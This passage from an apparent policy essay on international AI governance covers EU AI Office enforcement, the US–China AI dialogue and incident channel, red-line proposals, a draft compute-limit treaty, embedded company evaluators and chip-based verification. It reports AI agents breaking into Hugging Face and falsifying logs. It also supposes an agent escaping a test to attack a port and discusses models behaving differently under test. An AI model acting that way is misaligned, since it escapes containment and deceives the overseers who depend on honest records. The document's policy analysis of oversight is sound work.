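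A lack of staff may be one reason for caution. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The leaders of the drafting group wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. They contrasted the AI Office with Britain's institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster.

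### Objections from companies and from Washington

During the drafting, ACT (2024), a trade association for small technology firms, objected that extensive documentation would burden small companies disproportionately. The final code lets these companies file less detailed reports, and few of them can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, raised a more fundamental objection, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

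The Commission argues that the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put it in a quote in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. On Meta's point, both sides are partly right, because the procedure is clear but a company cannot know in advance whether the Commission will accept its view of an acceptable risk.

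The Commission has made concessions on other parts of the Act. It proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The US government objects to this kind of regulation in general, as Vance's speech in Paris showed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) expected the new powers to add to the tension between the Commission and American companies. But Washington's own suspension of Fable 5 was harsher in one respect than the European procedure, because by Anthropic's account it came without specific details of the concern. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings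 and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. However, the Commission can order urgent measures before any of this happens.

### Legislation came before joint testing

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, five months before the international network's first exercise, so joint testing cannot have caused it. A follower of Haas might see the law as spillover from trade rather than from testing, since 27 different sets of AI rules would hinder trade in the EU's single market.

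The code is a less clear case, because its drafters finished it after two of the network's exercises and may have learned something from them about how easily a test can understate a model's ability. But the code credits several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and does not mention joint tests.

The law influenced testing more than testing influenced the law. The Commission cannot judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate if it has to rely on the company's own results. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is therefore building secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself. This is a functional linkage, since the law needs tests to achieve its purpose, but the tests need not involve other governments because the Commission can work alone or hire experts.

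The AI Office helped run the network's hacking tests in 2025, and the code allows it to endorse the network as a source of information about risks. The drafting group's leaders wanted the AI Office to work closely with other governments too, because companies' reports will give it information that few others have. But those reports also contain trade secrets, which the Act requires the Commission to keep confidential, so it cannot freely share what it learns with the institutes in London or Washington.

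## The United States–China dialogue on testing and incidents

The United States and China are rivals, but in 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the US government began to talk about exchanging methods for testing models before release. The European Commission, by contrast, cannot freely share what it learns about AI models even with the United States, an ally. By AISI's figures, a capability limit that left China out would delay attackers by only about half a year, so an agreed limit depends more on the US and Chinese governments than on any pair of allies.

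### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to want a steadier relationship with Washington, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

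That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe a wider agreement that also kept AI out of nuclear command and control, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mentions only the decision to use the weapons. The roadmap calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

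In 2026 the contacts resumed:

- **May:** During Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **20–25 September:** The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, set up the dialogue and held a first session. Trump and Xi then confirmed it in Washington, together with a channel for AI incidents.
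- **10 November:** Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.
- **20 November:** Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

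As of 4 December, neither government appears to have published a text on the guardrails or announced that its testers had exchanged any methods. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes only military contacts, including slow work on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the two armed forces. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

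### What each government put in writing

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
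| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Account of Shenzhen | Military understanding and joint guardrails, both in spoken remarks | Written summary on preventing risks and keeping AI under human control |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept "AI" in its own text. The name itself matters little, but the episode is a reason not to treat an American account of an agreement as a Chinese commitment.

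That caution applies even more to the military understanding. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement issued after the talks included it. According to the Chinese summary quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general.

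Even on Bessent's account, the presidents agreed on how armed forces may use AI, not on how capable it may become. Either country could build a system able to plan and launch a major operation by itself, as long as a human took part in the decision to launch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI-compiled list of targets might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

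### What a warning would require

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. Chinese officials trace the break-in to American servers but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. A quick call from Washington could keep them from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for such a call, both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

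Domestic reporting is the strongest of the three links, because the US government cannot warn China about an incident it does not know about. Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute, since a company may report late or may not know what happened. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents falsified logs to hide their actions.

Neither country clearly has the reporting system that Triolo describes. The White House accord is voluntary. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public. The rules might therefore not cover an incident at a laboratory that offers no public service. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, on public evidence up to the end of August. It found that only six had relatively stable arrangements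 for reporting incidents and near misses, and only seven had them for notifying other countries and practising a joint response.

The threshold is easier to postpone. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing", in which the governments start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time. That would be enough to open the channel. But if nobody called, the Chinese officials in the port example could infer almost nothing from the silence unless Washington had promised to report every break-in by an AI agent. Given such a promise, the silence would suggest that Washington did not know about this one or did not want to admit to it. Governments that want to avoid misunderstandings therefore have a fairly good reason to agree on a threshold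 eventually.

The threshold for reporting an incident is harder to set. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese university's server and copied some files without damaging anything, the US government would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but makes each government reveal more of its companies' embarrassing failures to a rival.

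Unlike a capability threshold, this notification threshold describes an event rather than an ability. A weak model connected to a hospital's equipment could cross it, while a very capable model that stayed inside its sandbox would not. The two governments could therefore agree on what to report without agreeing on how dangerous any model is.

Finally, somebody has to judge the incident, possibly within hours. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Telling an accident from an attack requires staff who can read an agent's records and recognise when the agent has tampered with them. Triolo suggests that such staff could work in existing safety institutions, though the American institution had no permanent director in November.

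The channel also needs someone to answer it. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes that failure and quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants designated contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the two sides can set these up without trusting each other first, because they need only recognise that both are vulnerable.

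With all of this in place, Washington could warn Beijing, and Beijing could disconnect the port's computers. Neither would have to stop training a model or limit what the next one can do. If warnings became frequent, the channel's limits might lead the two governments to want common rules for containing agents during tests. Those rules would restrict where a model can act, and a developer could comply by improving its sandbox. The governments would need a capability limit only if they wanted to prevent incidents rather than warn each other about them, and found that containment kept failing.

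### What rivals can safely show each other about testing

Under Bessent's proposed exchange, each country would examine its own models and tell the other something about how it does so, which would not be joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as the British and American institutes' tests.

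Exchanging testing methods could improve safety without binding either side to restraint, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke at the same Brookings event as Chan. For example, if American testers have found a way to catch models that behave differently during a test, they can describe it to Chinese testers, who can use it on Chinese models and keep the results to themselves. Sheehan also mentioned tests for loss of control and the design of sandboxes.

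In a similar nuclear precedent from the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. The devices made each arsenal safer without reducing its size.

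Some AI test methods are harder to share. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

1. The work may make everyone's models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, improves both their safety and their performance.
2. The rival may gain more from the work than the government does.
3. The government may reveal sensitive information.
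4. The rival may use the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

The third risk is greatest in tests of whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers need the correct answers to grade the model, so a full set of questions and answers would itself be useful to a weapon maker. Hacking tests may raise the same difficulty if they use software flaws that only the testers know about. A protocol is much safer to share because it sets the test conditions without disclosing the questions. The two governments can therefore exchange general testing procedures more easily than tests for the most dangerous abilities.

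Giving each other access to models would be harder still for the two countries. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to let a Chinese institute query an unreleased American model thousands of times.

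Academic research can also partly substitute for official talks. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner in American research on AI safety. Scientists can therefore publish a good deal about test methods without their governments' help. But they cannot share what government testers have learned in classified work, which may matter most.

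### From exchanging methods to recognising results

The World Internet Conference report recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

The report comes from a programme that Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report's writing group works in China. Zeng, Lu Enmeng, Wang Zhengqi, Li Kai and Wang Peining represent Renmin's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing institute. Han Kaiyu and Chang Yao work for the World Internet Conference itself. Cao Gongce, Chen Yu, Xie Jiawei and Peng Yuxuan are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

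The report's contributors and commenters came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from several European organisations, but not from any American AI developer or government agency. It also states that it does not represent the position of any country. It is therefore better evidence of what Chinese specialists consider reasonable than of what the Chinese government would sign.

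The report's argument for the first steps resembles functional spillover, because a foreign regulator can make little use of an evaluation without comparing the test conditions. The report recommends that testers explain the scope of their work and separate what a model could do without safeguards from the risk that remains with them in place. It also proposes common benchmarks and joint attempts to make models misbehave under controlled conditions.

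Mutual recognition of test results would go much further than this. The Korean and Singaporean institutes, whose governments are on good terms, were unable to reproduce each other's scores, and mutual recognition would have required them to accept those scores anyway. American officials would have to accept a Chinese score, probably for a model they had not tested themselves.

Recognising another country's test results commits a government to less than recognising its safety judgements. If China accepts an American test result showing that a model completed 30% of a set of attacks, it can still draw its own conclusions. But accepting an American finding that the model is safe enough to sell would require the two countries to share a threshold for "safe enough". The report proposes recognition of results, so it may not require a shared threshold.

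It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the ability to roll a system back or shut it down. For open-weight models, it suggests phased releases that depend on capability and the risk of misuse. Its proposals for international cooperation cover measurement, verification and safeguards but do not include an agreed ceiling on capability, even though the specialists worked mostly without American participants and were free to recommend what they liked.

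### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He has argued that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China take the lead. Bessent also gives a security reason in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, slowing down would make the United States less safe even if the technology itself is risky.

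China has been less explicit. On 14 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry about American calls to slow the most advanced AI development, and about the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any particular way of slowing down.

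Beijing is suspicious mainly because it is behind. It has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up, and a pause would keep it behind if it held both countries at their present levels. Amodei's proposal also came with recommendations to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety.

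Chinese officials acknowledge that AI poses dangers. A government standards committee's safety framework lists AI that improves itself, deceives evaluators or breaks out of test environments, though the framework does not bind companies. According to the Chinese summary of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump's claim that Beijing also wanted to leave AI exactly where it is therefore overstated how far the two governments agreed.

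On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200 under licence, but nothing more advanced. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

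American chip controls give Washington a way to hold back Chinese AI without accepting any restraint of its own. For an official whose only worry is Chinese capability, they are therefore a substitute for an agreed limit. But they do nothing about accidents in American laboratories, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that American proposals for restraint are meant to keep China in second place. Brookings lists the relationship between the dialogue and chip controls among the matters the two sides still need to settle.

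### How much further the talks can go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The gap may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence, as cited in China Daily, put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from about 9% in May.

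James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, is also sceptical of anything resembling arms control. He says the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore accepts that an alert system could build confidence but expects it to do little to reduce competition between the two countries.

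People who are more hopeful mostly agree with the sceptics about the near future. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chan thinks it matters that Beijing has allowed its officials to talk at all. Sheehan hopes for "something short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. So they disagree with McGuire about whether a small arrangement will create reasons to extend it.

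The written record so far better supports McGuire's view. The September texts contain promises of talks and a channel, and the Chinese summary of Shenzhen adds only a general pledge to cooperate more. Bessent's planned exchange of test methods would go a little further, but when he announced it, he only expected it to happen.

The arrangement is also easy to abandon. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that it operates under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks, led by Bessent and He. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who meet regularly, but it could end if the trade truce, which runs only until January, collapses. Neither government would then lose much that it had come to rely on.

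There has been little time to test the hopeful view that a small arrangement creates reasons for a larger one. If it is right, the first real incident reported through the channel should show officials that the channel does not work without reporting rules or a common threshold, and they should then ask for them. So far, mainly outside analysts such as Triolo and Sun have made that argument in public.

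If Trump's "joint guardrails" include a limit, they could go well beyond McGuire's ceiling, but they would still be weak evidence for functional spillover. Trump's stated reason was that the technology "may be too super". He made the announcement while facing criticism over technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The two governments had not announced any joint tests. Any limit that followed would owe more to alarm about AI, which both leaders could have felt without a dialogue, than to problems their testers had met while working together.

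## Proposals that fix the consequence in advance

Washington and Beijing have not settled what should happen if a test in either country gives an alarming result. Some proposals would settle this in the first agreement instead of leaving it to later spillover. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested an early scheme of this kind for companies, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and respond to each failure with a coordinated pause. The developers would agree on this response in advance, though they could still dispute whether a model had failed.

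### Red lines and early warnings

In March 2024 senior Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and drew up a list of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own, or keep misleading its designers and regulators about such dangers. They also wrote that no system should seek undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The first three red lines are capability limits, since they restrict what a system is able to do, but the one on power is a rule of conduct that even a very capable model could obey.

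The scientists who met in Venice that September added early-warning thresholds below the red lines. If a model reached one, its developer would have to give the national authority much stronger evidence of safety. For hacking, a government might have set the warning at the first complete attack on The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview achieved in April 2026. If it had set the red line at OpenAI's Critical level, it would have had about five months between the warning and OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached that level. Judging by OpenAI's description of the level, Astra has probably also crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which no government had adopted.

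The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, added a deadline. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of red lines to the governments.

Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026 and will almost certainly miss the target. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, endorsed a statement launched by Finland and Norway. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and enable verification. If AI systems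 crossed defined thresholds, the institution would convene governments. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). With five weeks of 2026 left, he was asking for something vaguer than red lines, to be developed by late 2027. Some campaigners go much further and demand a stop to frontier AI altogether, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

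The deadline was short but not impossible. In 1974 American and Soviet delegates wrote most of a nuclear treaty in five weeks, after their leaders decided they wanted one.

### A draft treaty with the limit already in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. They want to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe, which they say may take decades.

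Like EU law, the draft measures training in total operations, but it sets a ban:

- **Below 10^22 operations:** anyone may train a model without approval.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24:** the developer needs approval, and the treaty's authorities monitor the run.
- **Above 10^24:** nobody may train a model.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training computation that triggers extra duties in the EU. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, is already above that limit. People could keep using existing models above the limit, but nobody could train new ones.

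Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not want this yet, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding more demanding measures as political will grows. The table marks the measures that an earlier one would make necessary.

| Measure | Does an earlier measure require it? |
|---|---|
| Hotlines between American and Chinese officials | No, this is the starting point |
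| Common standards for testing weapons knowledge | No, a hotline works without them |
| Notice of large data centres and planned training runs | No, though it could make a hotline more useful |
| Chip tracking and inspections | Only if the governments have agreed on a rule to check |
| Ban on training above 10^24 operations | No, this needs a fresh political decision |
| Restrictions on research into better training methods | Yes, the ban would fail without them |
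| Controls on countries outside the agreement | Yes, the ban would fail without them |

The early measures prepare for the ban but don't make it necessary. Two governments could run a hotline for decades, or track chips just to enforce export controls, without ever restricting their own AI training.

After the ban, the linkages become strong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, because researchers find better methods. If that continued, a run of 10^22 operations would match today's run of 10^24 after a little over four years:

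3^4.2 ≈ 100

Anyone could then use a training run too small to need approval to reach the ability the ban was meant to cap. The governments would have to either restrict the research itself or keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way. This is functional spillover in Lindberg's sense, but here the spillover starts from the limit, as it did when the 150-kiloton treaty needed a second agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions.

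In this plan, too, joint testing comes after the limit. A technical body would test the models that the treaty still allows, to learn how capable a given amount of training now makes a model and whether the thresholds need to change. Member governments might receive a summary of the results, and the body's director could share details if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Governments would get access to each other's models only if the owners granted it.

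### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. According to Fortune, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers did not specify when the tools should be used. Red-line campaigners, by contrast, want to fix the point at which AI must stop and leave governments to work out how.

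Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this sequence:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
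3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wanted progress to slow rather than stop. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. The later steps therefore depend on the first, but an evaluator can spend years checking that a company follows its own rules even if the industry never agrees to slow down. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and he says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

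Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same in a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, which would limit deployment but not development.

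By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to Anthropic's systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly equals that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

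Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this sort of commercial tie.

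OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that its models could secretly work against the company. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

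Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and may speak freely only to staff the company has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

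In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check is the main task Amodei gave evaluators, and its absence is the most serious gap. Even so, four months inside the company is far more than outside investigators had after the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that those investigators got six days on site.

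By November, Amodei no longer wanted to rely on voluntary steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law requiring embedded evaluators and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He still rejected a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. Such a law would fix a consequence in advance, but only inside one country. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that the parts on risk reports and testing would have "teeth", since a company could satisfy them on paper.

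### What inspectors would have to check

An evaluator invited by a company can ask the company's staff for help, but a government checking a rival has to allow for deliberate deception. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what that government would need to check.

Suppose China reports that one of its models failed a hacking test. American officials need to know that the testers used the model the developer deploys and not a weaker copy. The test must also prevent the Americans from stealing the model and the Chinese from seeing the questions. A trusted execution environment could help with both problems. This is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from each of them. Officials could compare the model tested inside it with the one in use later to confirm that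 they are the same. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

The officials would still not know whether the test had shown the model's full ability. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is not yet advanced enough to determine this for many important properties, even if the chips are secure.

A government bound by a limit must show that something has not happened anywhere on its territory. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training compute as their example because it is easier to define than a limit on ability. Inspectors would first have to find the country's AI chips, either by visiting and counting them or by having the chips report their location. They would then rule out facilities too small for a large training run and confirm that none is under way at the rest.

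The last task involves a form of bookkeeping. A data centre declares what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of that record as they can, and the hours they could not verify must be too few for a forbidden run. In a hypothetical case, each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, and the limit is the draft treaty's 10^24:

10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 280,000 chip-hours

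A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run would use less than 4% of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's activity to rule out a single violation. If ten such data centres could combine their unverified hours, inspectors would have to account for about 99.6% of the activity at each one.

Small facilities are also a problem, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The draft treaty bans clusters of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about two years for a run of 10^24 operations, but about a week for one of 10^22, which is large enough to need approval. A government could therefore hide a run that needs approval in a single legal cluster fairly easily, and could hide a forbidden run by linking many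 clusters.

Inspectors could verify the declared work by repeating part of it in a data centre that both countries trust, but that data centre would have to be built first. Scher and Thiergart think a simpler method is especially promising. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to read anyone's code.

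Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Verification therefore depends largely on how many foreign inspectors a government will admit. To verify a single test result, it might admit them to one secure room, but verifying a limit on training would require access to nearly every large data centre in the country. A limit on capabilities would be even harder to verify, since inspectors would have to find every powerful model and test each one reliably.

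### Objections to deciding early

A government that expects a hotline to end in a ban may refuse the hotline, just as several European governments resisted a common trade policy for services in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues answer with their stages, which let governments take easier steps now even if they lack the political will for the rest. This is a good answer, but it means the early stages no longer fix the consequence, because the treaty comes into force only if governments later choose it.

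A first agreement could instead oblige its members to negotiate the next one, as the 1974 nuclear treaty did, or to meet when a model crosses a threshold, as the 22 leaders suggested. Governments would find either promise easier to accept than an automatic ban, but either could end in a meeting where they decide nothing.

Thresholds that governments fix early may also be wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They deliberately chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The ban would therefore cover many models that people already use without disaster. The draft treaty lets its technical body change definitions and methods fairly quickly, unless the treaty's governing council vetoes the change. Amending the treaty itself requires consensus on the council, whose first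 members would be the United States and China. The consensus rule protects the limit from commercial pressure to relax it, but it also lets either country block an amendment to tighten it.

The hardest objection is that a rival may defect. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. To deter countries from leaving, their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could respond to a secret superintelligence project with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. They could do the same to countries that never joined.

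Unlike joint testing, these provisions would meet the condition that abandoning the agreement has serious consequences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. The provisions also strengthen the first objection, because a government that signed would be agreeing in advance that others could legitimately bomb its data centres, and governments may never sign a plan tough enough to deter defection.

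Amodei proposes keeping American controls on chip exports while the United States and China talk, so that China would start from behind if it broke a deal. That might reassure Congress, but Beijing already suspects that American proposals for restraint are meant to keep it behind.
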